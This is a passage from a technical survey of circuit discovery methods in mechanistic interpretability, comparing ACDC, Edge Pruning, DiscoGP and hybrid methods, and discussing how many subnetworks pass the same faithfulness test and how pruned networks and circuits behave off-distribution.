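Edge attribution patching with a cutoff is one-shot removal. ACDC, from Conmy and colleagues, removes edges iteratively, testing them one by one from the output backwards. For each edge, it substitutes the activation from the altered prompt and measures the KL divergence from the full model's output. If the divergence rises by less than a threshold, ACDC removes the edge permanently and tests the next one in the reduced graph.

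ACDC tests edges one at a time and removes any edge whose removal raises the divergence by less than a threshold, whereas the iterative pruning methods above look for the least important edge at each step. ACDC's result can therefore depend on the order of the tests. With an OR gate, it removes whichever input it tests first and keeps the other. Small increases in divergence can also accumulate, because the threshold applies to each edge separately. With a threshold of 0.001, a thousand removals could together raise the divergence by almost 1.

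### Edge Pruning

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, replace this sequence of decisions with a learned mask. Each edge has a switch z, which blends original and altered activations as in the test of a finished circuit, except that z can take any value between 0 and 1. Gradient descent then minimises

KL(full model ‖ circuit) + λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)²

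Here s is the fraction of edges removed, and t is a target that rises during training. The method adjusts λ₁ and λ₂ during training to keep pushing towards a smaller circuit.

An edge whose switch z has an intermediate value, such as 0.5, passes on a blend of activations from two prompts, and rounding z changes what the circuit computes. The method therefore draws each switch from a random distribution that extends slightly below 0 and above 1, then clips the result to between 0 and 1, so many switches land on exactly 0 or 1 during training.

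The table compares the three procedures on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, with 96.6% of the edges removed. For each, it gives the KL divergence from the full model and the time on one GPU.

| Method | Procedure | 200 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | One-shot | 3.47 (21 seconds) | 3.78 (3.4 hours) |
| ACDC | Iterative | 0.92 (5.2 hours) | Too slow to run |
| Edge Pruning | Learned mask | 0.25 (46 minutes) | 0.20 (51 minutes) |

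A random choice between the two names would give a divergence of about 0.69, so only Edge Pruning did better than chance. An Edge Pruning circuit with 1.2% of the edges was also as faithful as an ACDC circuit with 3.2%. The gap between the methods was smaller on an easier version of the task that used a single sentence template.

Edge Pruning has an advantage in this comparison because it directly minimises the divergence shown in the table. Bhaskar and colleagues measured the results on separate test prompts, so the circuits had not simply memorised the training examples.

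The method also works on much larger models, such as CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.9 million edges. There it found a circuit of 1,041 edges for evaluating true-or-false expressions, which took about 35 hours on 32 GPUs. The circuit was right 79.25% of the time, close to the full model's 82%, but the two gave different answers on 10% of the prompts.

### Two circuits with known answers

Nobody knows the correct circuit in an ordinary language model in advance, so Bhaskar and colleagues also tested Edge Pruning on two small transformers built with Tracr, which compiles a program into a transformer's weights. One program computes the proportion of x's seen so far in a sequence, and the other reverses a list. Edge Pruning recovered both circuits with no missing or extra edges.

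The match with the compiled circuits is better evidence of mechanistic faithfulness than a high output score, because the compiled program determines which edges the model uses. But the two compiled models have only two and three layers, and they don't show whether the method can handle the redundancy that training produces in larger models. The pressure towards small circuits also needed careful tuning. For the list-reversing program, Bhaskar and colleagues found it easy to apply too much or too little until they trained for longer. In a model whose circuit is unknown, a researcher would have no correct answer to check the setting against.

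### DiscoGP

Yu and colleagues' DiscoGP learns switches for individual weights as well as edges, and replaces removed parts with zeros. Its loss has terms for faithfulness, size and completeness. The completeness term trains the circuit's complement to give every candidate answer the same probability.

On the indirect object task, DiscoGP kept 2.0% of the edges and 1.8% of the weights and chose the right name on every test prompt. An ACDC circuit with 2.5% of the edges was right 51.6% of the time, which is close to chance. This comparison puts ACDC at a disadvantage because it selected its edges by patching but was tested with the removed edges set to zero.

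The completeness results on this task are less informative. Removing the DiscoGP circuit reduced the model's accuracy to 49.2%, and removing the ACDC circuit reduced it to 50.6%. Both accuracies are at chance, as the test requires. The ACDC circuit passed even though it could not do the task on its own, since a set of edges can be necessary for a behaviour without being sufficient for it.

### Hybrids and node masks

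One-shot scores are fast and learned masks are more faithful, so several methods combine them. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) first runs EAP with a lenient cutoff, then applies Edge Pruning to the surviving edges. It also uses the EAP scores to set the starting values of the switches.

With 94% of GPT-2 small's edges removed, the hybrid of EAP and Edge Pruning took 1,579 seconds on the indirect object task, versus 2,921 for Edge Pruning alone. Its KL divergence was almost the same (0.188 versus 0.190), and its logit difference was slightly lower (3.42 versus 3.48). The hybrid also kept all four S-inhibition heads, which direct the name movers away from the repeated name. EAP alone lost some of them at high sparsity.

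Gu and colleagues attribute this to cooperation between heads, which gives each S-inhibition head a low score on its own. The lenient first cutoff keeps these heads so that Edge Pruning can evaluate them together. The cutoff has to be lenient enough, though, because Edge Pruning can't restore a backup that EAP scored at zero and discarded. The experiment covered one task in one model, with an untuned cutoff.

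Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery*, save memory by learning switches for heads, MLP blocks and neurons instead of edges. Their method needed about 6 GB, compared with 33 GB for Edge Pruning. On the indirect object task, their circuit has 21 heads, compared with 41 for Edge Pruning, and its average logit difference is 3.20, almost identical to the full model's 3.18. But its KL divergence is 0.60, higher than Edge Pruning's 0.36.

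This circuit contains no heads from the second to the ninth layer. It therefore leaves out all four S-inhibition heads, which are in the eighth and ninth layers and which Wang and colleagues considered central to the mechanism. The circuit may choose the name by a different route. Alternatively, the removed heads may still contribute, because patching supplies their activations from the altered prompt. If that prompt has new names in the same order, those activations could still indicate which position holds the repeated name. The matching logit difference fits both explanations.

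### Importance in the subnetwork and in the full model

After the first removal, rescoring measures importance in a network that is no longer the original. A search can then improve output faithfulness by discarding parts that the full model relies on. This can happen even when the parts don't interact. Suppose four parts contribute to the logit difference as follows, for a total of 4.0:

| Part | a | b | c | d |
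|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | +3.0 | +1.2 | −1.3 | +1.1 |

Suppose we want a circuit of two parts. One-shot removal keeps a and c, which have the largest effects, but the output is only 1.7. An iterative search that stays as close as possible to the full model's output of 4.0 first removes d, which leaves 2.9, and then c, which brings the output to 4.2. The final circuit, a and b, has a faithfulness score of 1.05. But c had the second-largest effect in the full model, and the search dropped it only because removing it offsets the removal of d. A learned mask could do slightly better by keeping a and d, for an output of 4.1, but it would also drop c.

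Bhaskar and colleagues tested part of this concern. For each edge in four of their circuits, they measured the KL divergence after removing it from the circuit and, separately, from the full model. Edges that mattered in the model also mattered in the circuit, and the two effects were almost linearly related. Some edges had no effect in the model but a small effect in the circuit, perhaps because the circuit lacked the model's backups. These results suggest that most of the important edges in the circuits were not artefacts of the search. However, the test covered only edges kept in the circuits, so it could not detect a missing part like c.

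A defender of rescoring can reply that importance in the intact model is also an unreliable standard. When rescoring prevents the removal of one input of an OR gate, the circuit resembles the model more closely and reproduces its output more faithfully. So a part that gains importance during the search, as the backup name movers did, may belong to the original mechanism.

This reply is convincing for parts that rescoring keeps, but it doesn't justify dropping c, whose effect was already large in the intact model. DiscoGP's completeness term might not detect the mistake. The removed parts c and d together give a logit difference of −0.2, so the complement has almost no preference between the names, as expected if the circuit were complete. A more direct check is to ablate each removed part separately in the full model. This would reveal c's effect, because removing c raises the logit difference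 from 4.0 to 5.3.

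## How many different subnetworks pass the same test

A circuit search returns one subnetwork, and researchers test whether it reproduces the model's answers. Passing is weaker evidence for that subnetwork if many others would also pass. GPT-2 small's graph of 32,491 edges contains more than 10¹⁹⁰⁰ subgraphs with exactly 1,000 edges, so an enormous number could pass even if they are a tiny fraction of the total.

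Nobody can count all the subnetworks that pass a given test in a large network. Pruning researchers have instead scrambled the subnetworks their methods chose and checked whether the scrambled versions performed equally well. Circuit researchers have counted every passing circuit in very small networks and repeated the same search many times in larger ones.

### Lottery tickets

Frankle and Carbin's lottery ticket hypothesis holds that a large untrained network contains a small subnetwork that can learn the task on its own. To find one, they trained the full network, deleted the smallest weights, reset the remaining weights to their values before training, and trained again with the deleted weights fixed at zero. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (Zhou, Lan and colleagues, 2019) recounts that some of these subnetworks matched the full network with 95% or more of the weights deleted. The subnetworks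 trained poorly from new random starting values, so Frankle and Carbin used the term "winning ticket" for a successful combination of starting values and mask, the choice of which weights to keep.

Zhou and colleagues found that in small image classifiers, the signs of the starting weights mattered more than their exact values. When they set every remaining weight in a layer to the same size but kept each weight's original sign, the subnetwork trained as well as the original ticket.

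Because researchers train a winning ticket after selecting it, its accuracy shows what the subnetwork can learn but not how the trained full network produced its answers.

### Shuffling the kept weights

Su, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, tested whether it matters which individual weights a method keeps. They took masks from lottery tickets, SNIP and GraSP, which tries to preserve gradient flow through the network. They then randomly shuffled the positions of the kept weights within each layer, leaving the number in each layer unchanged. After training, the shuffled subnetworks were as accurate as the originals on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Accuracy also held up when they chose the masks using images with scrambled pixels and random labels.

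They then chose the masks without any data, using a simple formula to set the fraction of weights to keep in each layer, with a larger fraction in the early layers, and picking which weights to keep at random. With 95% of the weights removed from a 32-layer residual network, these random subnetworks reached 91.6% accuracy, compared with 91.2% to 91.8% for the three pruning methods.

*Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) found the same with SNIP, GraSP, SynFlow and magnitude pruning on untrained networks. Shuffling the masks within layers never hurt accuracy and sometimes improved it. GraSP did equally well with its ranking reversed, keeping the weights it had ranked least useful. The methods chose useful proportions of weights to keep in each layer, but their choices of individual weights added nothing.

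The choice of weights did matter in networks that were already trained. When Frankle and colleagues pruned by magnitude after training, shuffling the mask lowered accuracy. SNIP and SynFlow also became more sensitive to shuffling when applied later in training. Su and colleagues found a similar effect with a method that keeps the trained values of the remaining weights and then retrains them. Shuffling those values within each layer lowered the residual network's accuracy from 93.0% to 91.3%. This loss is small given that the shuffle destroyed most of what the weights had learned, so retraining can repair much of the damage.

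A newer method, described in *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025), also passes the shuffling test. Its subnetworks did better than shuffled versions, especially when few weights remained. The method's layer proportions were similar to those of other methods, so its advantage probably came from the individual weights it chose.

### Masks on untrained networks

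A mask can also make a network perform a task without training its weights. An untrained network recognises handwritten digits about 10% of the time, which is chance. Zhou and colleagues trained a copy of such a network and noted which weights ended up large and kept their original sign. In the untrained network, they kept only those weights, at their random starting values, and deleted the rest. This masked network recognised up to 80% of the digits, and a similar mask reached 24% on CIFAR-10, while random masks left accuracy at chance. Replacing the kept weights with constants of the same sign raised the two figures to 86% and 41%.

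*What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) used a search algorithm called edge-popup to extend this to a much harder task. In a wide 50-layer network with random weights, the search found a subnetwork that classified photographs from the large ImageNet collection as well as a trained 34-layer network did.

In both cases the full network couldn't do the task, so the ability came from the choice of mask. Zhou and colleagues therefore describe masking as a form of training.

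### Which results apply to circuits

The lottery ticket results and the shuffling results on untrained networks are weak evidence about circuits, because researchers don't retrain circuits. Without retraining, a random subgraph of a trained model usually fails, so a circuit that does better than a shuffled version of itself has passed a fairly easy test. But the shuffling results still raise the question of whether the evidence for a circuit supports claims about individual edges or only about the layers or components they belong to.

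The results on masks for untrained networks are more relevant because, as in Edge Pruning, the weights stay fixed and only the mask is learned. If a search over masks can build a digit classifier out of random weights, it might also assemble a trained model's parts into a computation the model itself doesn't perform.

Circuit discovery should be less likely than weight pruning to produce a subnetwork that computes something the full model doesn't, for two reasons. A mask over edges between heads and MLP blocks allows far fewer combinations than a mask over individual weights, so it leaves less room to create a new computation. Many circuit searches also select for matching the full model's output rather than the correct answers, which would rule out a circuit that solves a task the model can't do. However, researchers usually study tasks that the model does well, where its outputs and the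 correct answers are nearly the same, so matching the output does little to rule out a circuit that reaches the right answer by a different method.

### Every passing circuit in a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues studied networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They ran each of its subgraphs with the rest of the network deleted and found 85 that gave the right answer on every test input.

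They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit as a set of logic gates. A valid interpretation had to assign every neuron a gate consistent with its activations. Each circuit had 535.8 valid interpretations on average, for a total of about 45,500.

One neuron can have two interpretations that both fit every activation. Suppose it adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes OR if we count any activation above 0 as "on", and AND if we count only 2 as "on".

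The total probably overstates the number of different mechanisms. The two descriptions in this example concern the same arithmetic. Circuits also don't have to be minimal to count toward the 85, so adding a harmless edge to a passing circuit produces another one, and even the full network would qualify. But Méloux and colleagues found that requiring sparsity still left more than one explanation.

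The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. Increasing the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one explanation. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, though there was no clear further reduction beyond four gates. This suggests that spare capacity is part of the cause. Language models are much larger but also learn many more tasks, so we can't infer from these results how many explanations to expect for one of their behaviours.

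A larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Each of these layers before the output had only three neurons, so the result shows that many circuits can pass the same test on more realistic data, but not that this happens in large layers.

### How much EAP-IG's circuits vary

In larger models, researchers can repeat a search and check whether it finds the same circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, did this with EAP-IG on three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They created 100 datasets by sampling the original prompts with replacement and extracted a circuit from each.

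Pairs of circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.561. This index is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number of edges in at least one of them. For two circuits of equal size, 0.561 means that about 72% of the edges in one are also in the other. Circuits were more consistent when the researchers generated new datasets, with an average of about 0.79, or paraphrased the prompts, with an average of about 0.80.

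Some of this variation comes from the model. Even with exact patching, an edge's effect differed between prompts, with a standard deviation often close to half its average. EAP's estimates varied more, with a standard deviation often larger than the average. An edge's average score can therefore depend heavily on which prompts are in the dataset, and if a cutoff decides which edges to keep, a small change in score can add an edge to the circuit or remove one.

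Changing the settings had a larger effect. On the Greater-Than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Méloux and colleagues tried seven variants of the method and compared each circuit with the most typical one. The lowest Jaccard index was 0.086, between circuits of 10 and 28 edges, which means they shared only three edges. Yet each gave a different answer from the full model on about 20% of prompts, so the usual test would hardly distinguish them.

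On the indirect object task, the overlap between circuits was as low as 0.071, but every circuit disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. Because these circuits failed the test, we can't infer from their differences how many different circuits would pass it.

Méloux and colleagues also distinguish instability from non-identifiability. Instability means the result changes with the data or settings, and more prompts or better estimates might reduce it. Non-identifiability means several explanations would fit equally well even with unlimited data. Their experiments measure instability, which is consistent with non-identifiability but doesn't prove it. They tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index across resampled datasets is above 0.8.

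### Seventy-five copying circuits

Bayat Makou and colleagues studied circuits that do reproduce most of the model's performance. In their task, a model reads five random words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and should continue with the sixth. They drew the words from four bands of frequency in the training data and added a control condition that mixed the bands. They used ACDC to extract three circuits for each of the five conditions in five Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In the four larger models, the circuits kept roughly 80% or more of the full model's accuracy.

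Repeated searches within one word-frequency band found circuits that differed almost as much as circuits from different bands. The average Jaccard index within a band was 0.795 in the smallest model and 0.385 in the largest, compared with 0.763 and 0.366 between bands. The differences between bands are therefore weak evidence that the circuits specialise in common or rare words.

To test for specialisation, the researchers started with the edges that appeared in all five conditions and added those found in only one. Specialised edges should help mainly in the condition they came from, but the added edges improved accuracy in the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as in their own.

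The edges common to all five conditions recovered only 14% to 71% of the full circuits' accuracy, with the lowest figure in the largest model. Adding the edges found in three or more conditions raised this to at least 99% in every model with more than 70 million parameters. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave a similar result.

Redundancy could explain why the strict core works so poorly. Suppose a circuit needs one of three interchangeable edges, and each search keeps one of them at random. Three searches will all keep the same edge only one time in nine, so the edges they share usually won't form a working circuit. At least two will agree seven times in nine. A majority vote will then keep that edge but discard the other two, even though the full model may also use them. Majority voting can therefore produce a circuit that is stable and has high output faithfulness but is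 incomplete.

### A task with two known routes

These results would mean little if the method could not detect different mechanisms, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on the cue at the start of the prompt, the model had to either copy a word from earlier in the prompt or ignore the prompt and recall a memorised answer. Ablation showed that in six of the trained models, copying depended on attention heads and recall on MLP blocks.

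Circuits for the same rule had an average Jaccard index of 0.789 and worked almost perfectly on each other's test prompts. Circuits for different rules had an index of 0.211, and adding the edges specific to one rule did not improve performance on the other. The method can therefore detect two mechanisms when they use largely separate parts of a network, but it might miss subtler differences, such as those between mechanisms that share many heads.

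### Counting edges the search rejected

The same study found that source-level evaluation, a common way of testing circuits, hides much of this variation. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the edges that the search selected, while source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. A head selected for a single connection can therefore still send its output along all its outgoing edges.

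Source-level evaluation raised the accuracy of the edges common to all five conditions by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. It made a set of edges that could barely do the task alone look almost as good as the full model. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that most circuit studies test components this way.

If a circuit works only when the test restores edges that the search rejected, its score can't support a claim about the selected edges, though it may support one about which components matter. Similarly, accuracy with SNIP depended on the number of weights in each layer rather than on the particular weights.

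### One mechanism or several

One conclusion is that researchers who find a circuit have not necessarily found the mechanism. If another sample of prompts would have produced a circuit with different edges and an equally good score, then the choice between the two circuits depends on the search and the data. A diagram of one circuit can then make the model's internal connections look much more certain than the evidence justifies.

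Bayat Makou and colleagues favour another interpretation, that their circuits are different samples from a set of interchangeable subgraphs that perform the same computation. The edges common to all conditions support this. In the models above 70 million parameters, the heads that attend to an earlier copy of the prompt and retrieve the next word are concentrated in these edges. The edges that vary between conditions are more likely to involve heads with diffuse attention or heads that attend mainly to the start of the text. A claim that the model copies using the heads that retrieve the next word could therefore be sound even if the complete list of edges is not.

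Having several explanations may not matter for some purposes. Méloux and colleagues note that one could require an explanation only to predict the model's behaviour or help people control it. But even this standard requires more than a good output score, because two circuits that agree on the test prompts can lead to different predictions about what happens when someone disables a particular head.

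Transfer between conditions is also limited evidence for a single mechanism. In the earlier example of two identical sub-circuits, a circuit containing only A and one containing only B would both work in every condition, even though the model contains two routes. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge this limit, saying that their results directly show that searches are unstable and that different subgraphs can work equally well, but are only consistent with the model having several independent pathways.

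Two of their other tests leave the same question open. Removing any of the 75 circuits from the full model reduced accuracy to zero or almost zero, which makes a completely separate backup unlikely but doesn't rule out one that shares an early head with the circuit. The researchers also replaced the residual stream at the last position with its value on a prompt from another frequency band. In the four larger models, the output followed the other prompt at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as it did with prompts from the same band. This replacement worked best in the last few layers, where the stream may already contain the answer. Two different mechanisms that represent their answers the same way would pass this test equally well.

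Differences between circuits can also indicate real differences in computation. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, compared edge scores in Gemma-2-2B for 64 kinds of addition problem, each with a different combination of number lengths. The scores fell into about five groups, although all 64 formed one group under a looser standard for how similar two sets of scores must be to match. Problems with a longer first number were in a different group from those with a longer second number, and reversing the lengths could change the model's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. This match between the groups and the model's accuracy is a reason not to dismiss the differences as noise. Testing each group's circuit on the other groups' problems would help show whether the model uses different methods for them.

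A more direct way to compare two circuits is to take the full model and remove the edges that appear in only one of them. Let D₁ be the edges found only in the first circuit and D₂ those found only in the second. The effects of removing D₁ alone, D₂ alone, and both together suggest how the circuits relate to the model.

| Remove D₁ | Remove D₂ | Remove both | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
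| No change | No change | No change | The model doesn't need either set, so the difference may not matter |
| No change | No change | Large drop | The sets are backups for each other, and each circuit is incomplete |
| Large drop | No change | Large drop | The model relies on D₁, so the second circuit is missing something important |
| Large drop | Large drop | Large drop | The model relies on both sets, and each circuit is incomplete |

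Only the first result fits well with the idea that the circuits are interchangeable descriptions of one mechanism. Even then, a third route or cancellation within a set could hide a drop. The test is therefore more informative if researchers repeat it on smaller groups of edges and search the damaged model for backups.

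## Behaviour on inputs unlike those used for selection

An importance score is usually an average over a set of inputs, so a part that matters only on inputs that are rare in that set, or missing from it, can score close to zero. Suppose one head raises the logit difference by 2.0 on a kind of prompt that makes up 5% of the data and does nothing elsewhere, while another raises it by 0.3 on every prompt. The two heads average 0.1 and 0.3, so a cutoff of 0.2 removes the first. The circuit then loses 2.0 on every rare prompt, but its average over the whole dataset falls by only 0.1.

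The problem is worse for off-distribution inputs, which differ in kind from those used to choose the parts. Pruning researchers examined the problem in image classifiers between 2019 and 2021. Their experiments show how much an average can hide, although those networks are old and small by current standards.

### Images on which pruned networks change their answer

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 networks at each of several pruning levels and 30 more without pruning. They removed the smallest weights gradually during training. The table gives their results on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

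| Weights removed | Accuracy | Classes affected | Images with a new majority answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |

A class counts as affected if its accuracy changed by significantly more or less than overall accuracy did. An image has a new majority answer if the most common answer among the 30 pruned networks differs from the most common answer among the 30 unpruned ones. With 90% of the weights removed, accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points, but 10% of the test images had a new majority answer.

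Pruning did not cause all of these changes. Storing the weights as 16-bit numbers left accuracy at 76.65%, but the majority answer changed on 2,019 images. Two groups of separately trained networks probably disagree on about that many images even without pruning, so the effect of pruning is clear only at the higher levels.

Many of the affected images were also hard to classify. The unpruned networks classified only 40% of them correctly, compared with 77% of all test images. When 85 people examined a sample, they found several objects in 59% of the affected images, compared with 40% of the others, and wrong or inadequate labels on 20%, compared with 9%. A changed answer on a mislabelled photograph matters little for compression, but it still matters for explaining the original network, because the pruned network no longer predicts what the original does. Mozer and Smolensky's trimmed network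 of 1988 is a small example, since it was wrong only on the one input that its missing exception unit had handled.

Pruning reduced accuracy more when Hooker and colleagues corrupted the images. On clean images, removing 90% of the weights lowered accuracy by about 5% of its original value. The loss was 8% on images with changed brightness and 40% on images with shot noise, a kind of random speckle.

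### How much pruning a network tolerates

In *Lost in Pruning* (2021), Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues compared pruned networks with the networks they came from. They measured the largest share of weights they could remove, with retraining, before accuracy fell more than 0.5 percentage points below the original network's on the same data.

How much of a network could be pruned depended on the test images. With magnitude pruning, two classifiers of small photographs each tolerated the removal of 98% of their weights on the standard test. On corrupted images, one tolerated the removal of 96% but the other only 81%, a difference the standard test did not reveal. A smaller network tolerated the removal of 85% of its weights on clean images. It tolerated no pruning when the researchers added enough random noise to the images, although people could still recognise the objects.

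The pruned networks nevertheless behaved like their originals in some ways. Liebenwein and colleagues found the 10% of pixels that most influenced the original network's answer and hid the rest of the image. Networks pruned from that original could still classify the image confidently, but a separately trained network could not. The pruned networks also agreed with their original on noisy images more often than the separately trained network did. This is evidence that pruning and retraining preserve some of the original computation, at least until pruning becomes so severe that accuracy collapses.

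Other researchers found that pruned networks can remain robust. In *Towards improving robustness of compressed CNNs*, Hoffmann, Agnihotri and colleagues (2021) removed half the weights from a 50-layer network already trained on heavily distorted images. Its error on corrupted photographs rose only from 20.6% to 20.8%, but its error on a test set with a kind of shift other than image corruption rose from 40.9% to 45.0%. In a smaller network, they could remove 90% of the weights with little loss of robustness and sometimes a gain. *A Winning Hand* (2021) also reports that compression can improve robustness to unfamiliar inputs.

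These results are consistent with the earlier ones because training data can make up for much of what pruning removes. Liebenwein and colleagues recovered much of the lost tolerance by adding nine kinds of corruption during training and retraining, although the corruptions they kept for testing were of similar types. A circuit search has no retraining step, so it can't recover robustness this way. The contrary results show that a small network can be robust, but they don't show that a fixed network stays robust when parts are removed.

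### The examples used for scoring

Calibration data are the examples used to compute pruning scores. Magnitude pruning needs none, so its failures on noisy images must come from the loss of the weights or from the data used in retraining. Scores based on gradients or activations also depend on the calibration data, so different examples can change which parts survive. Hinostroza and colleagues suspected this effect in some of their results on pruned language models.

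Rai and colleagues measured how the scoring data affects circuits by mixing prompts from two tasks, indirect object identification and sequence completion (continuing a repeated list of names). They used EAP-IG and kept 5% of GPT-2 small's edges. The table gives each circuit's faithfulness score on both tasks.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Indirect object | Sequence completion |
|---|---|---|
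| Indirect object only | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Sequence completion only | −0.47 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The sequence circuit did worse on the indirect object task than the empty circuit, but including a modest share of indirect object prompts in the data corrected this. When they made up 30% of it, the circuit reached 88% of the score of a circuit found on that task alone, and at 40% it matched that score.

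In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit found on an equal mix of addition problems and entity-binding prompts (which ask which object is in a given box) appears to combine two circuits rather than reveal a shared one. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. When its edges were compared with those of the separate circuits for each task, 15% appeared only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, 28% in both and 2% in neither.

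A high faithfulness score is therefore weak evidence that a circuit contains a single mechanism. If the prompts for one task involve two mechanisms and the researcher doesn't know it, they might look for one algorithm in a circuit that contains parts of both. Circuits don't always mix mechanisms this way, however. When Rai and colleagues used plain EAP on the same mixture of addition and entity binding, the circuit scored 0.71 on addition and only 0.08 on entity binding, so the search had mostly kept one task and dropped the other.

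### Circuits across versions of one task

Rai and colleagues next asked whether a circuit still works when the task stays the same but the prompts change. They wrote 32 versions of four tasks, changing the wording, the number of items or the kind of label, and found a separate circuit for each version in up to three models. They then tested circuits on other versions of the same task.

Let f(A, B) be the score of the circuit found on version A when tested on version B. Transfer from A to B fails if

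f(B, B) − f(A, B) > ε

where ε is a margin for chance variation. To set it, they resampled the test prompts twice, noted how far the circuit's two scores differed, and repeated this 2,000 times. The margin is the difference that only 5% of repetitions exceeded, taken from whichever of the two versions varied more. Typical margins were about 0.06.

Of 136 pairs of versions, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction and 7 in neither. All nine pairs for sequence completion transferred in both directions, so changing a prompt doesn't always prevent transfer. The seven pairs that transferred in neither direction included the change from names to labels such as "Person X" in the indirect object task, which failed in all three models.

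The largest reported example of a one-way failure comes from entity binding in Qwen2.5-7B. Each prompt lists eight objects in eight boxes and asks about one of them. The circuit found on questions about the first object scored 0.27 on questions about the eighth, while the circuit found on questions about the eighth scored 0.93 on them. The paper's main text describes this as a fall from 0.93 to 0.27 for the first circuit, but its detailed results list that circuit's score on its own prompts as 0.80, which is still a large drop.

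The overall counts are harder to interpret partly because the margin covers variation in the test prompts but not in the search. Repeated searches can find different circuits even on the same kind of prompt. Circuits found on two halves of one version's data had a Jaccard index of 0.58. For circuits from different versions, the median index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, so most of them overlapped almost as much as circuits from the same version.

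The circuit found on one version of a prompt is also not always the best available standard for judging other circuits on that version. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on ordinary indirect object prompts scored 0.73 on those prompts, while a circuit found only on prompts that name the giver first scored 0.85 on them. If a transfer test compares a circuit with version B's own circuit, a weak circuit for B makes the test easier to pass.

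Finally, the rule passes circuits that overshoot the full model's score of 1. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on prompts with eight objects scored 1.98 on prompts with two, while the circuit found on two-object prompts scored 1.11 there. The eight-object circuit passes, but a test based on distance from 1 would reject it.

Grouping the prompts before searching can avoid averaging different mechanisms. Rai and colleagues scored the edges on each prompt separately, grouped prompts with similar scores, and found a circuit for each group. In the seven pairs that failed both ways, at least 87% of the prompts fell into groups dominated by one version, compared with 50% for random groups. For the other pairs, the circuits from these groups showed no consistently clearer pattern than circuits from random groups. The method may therefore find large differences in computation but miss smaller ones.

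Circuits found with learned masks can also transfer in only one direction. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) trained a 58-million-parameter transformer on ten string-editing operations, then learned a circuit of neurons for each. The circuit for repeating a string also copied strings correctly 90% of the time. The copying circuit never repeated a string correctly, although repeating a string means copying it twice. The full model repeated strings correctly 94% of the time. The copying circuit may lack parts needed to start the second copy. The test also makes transfer harder, because Mondorf and colleagues replaced every removed neuron with its average on copying prompts, even when they tested repetition.

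### Failures on ordinary prompts

A circuit can also fail on individual prompts of the kind used to find it. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the worst failures of three published circuits instead of measuring their average performance. For each task, they calculated the KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's output on a million pairs of original and altered prompts.

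When the altered prompt had the same place and object as the original, the indirect object circuit had an average divergence of 0.59 and a maximum of 8.83. If the model were certain of one name, a divergence of 8.83 would mean the circuit gave that name a probability of about 0.00015. The Greater-Than circuit was much more reliable, with an average of 0.08 and a maximum of 0.60.

The ten listed indirect object failures look like ordinary prompts. In one, Stephen and Jacob are at a house and Jacob gives someone a necklace. The model's top answer is "Stephen", while the circuit's is "Jacob". In all ten cases, the model's top answer is the recipient and the circuit's is the giver. The giver appears in the altered prompt in only three cases. In the other seven, the circuit must have taken the giver's name from the original prompt, not directly from the replacement activations.

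Other failures do seem to come from the replacement activations. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso paired original and altered prompts at random, the average divergence rose from 0.59 to 5.15. In most of the worst cases, the circuit's top answer was "them". That answer fits the altered prompts, in which a third person gives something to two others, but not the original ones. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend random pairing by arguing that the proposed mechanism shouldn't depend on the place or object. But a test that introduces another prompt's answer is a poor measure of what the circuit itself lacks. Wang and colleagues had built the circuit with average activations, which don't favour the answer to any one prompt.

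The researchers noticed that the worst prompts often involved a kiss or a necklace, and suggested that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. The hypothesis is reasonable, but their data contained only eight objects, and some of the worst prompts involved a basketball. They did not identify the parts responsible.

Testing more prompts can bound how often large failures occur. Suppose we test n random prompts, sort the divergences from low to high and take the one at rank ⌈(p + ε)n⌉, where p is a percentile written as a fraction, ε is a safety margin and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The probability that this value is at least as high as the true percentile p is

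P(Y ≤ ⌈(p + ε)n⌉ − 1), with Y ~ Binomial(n, p)

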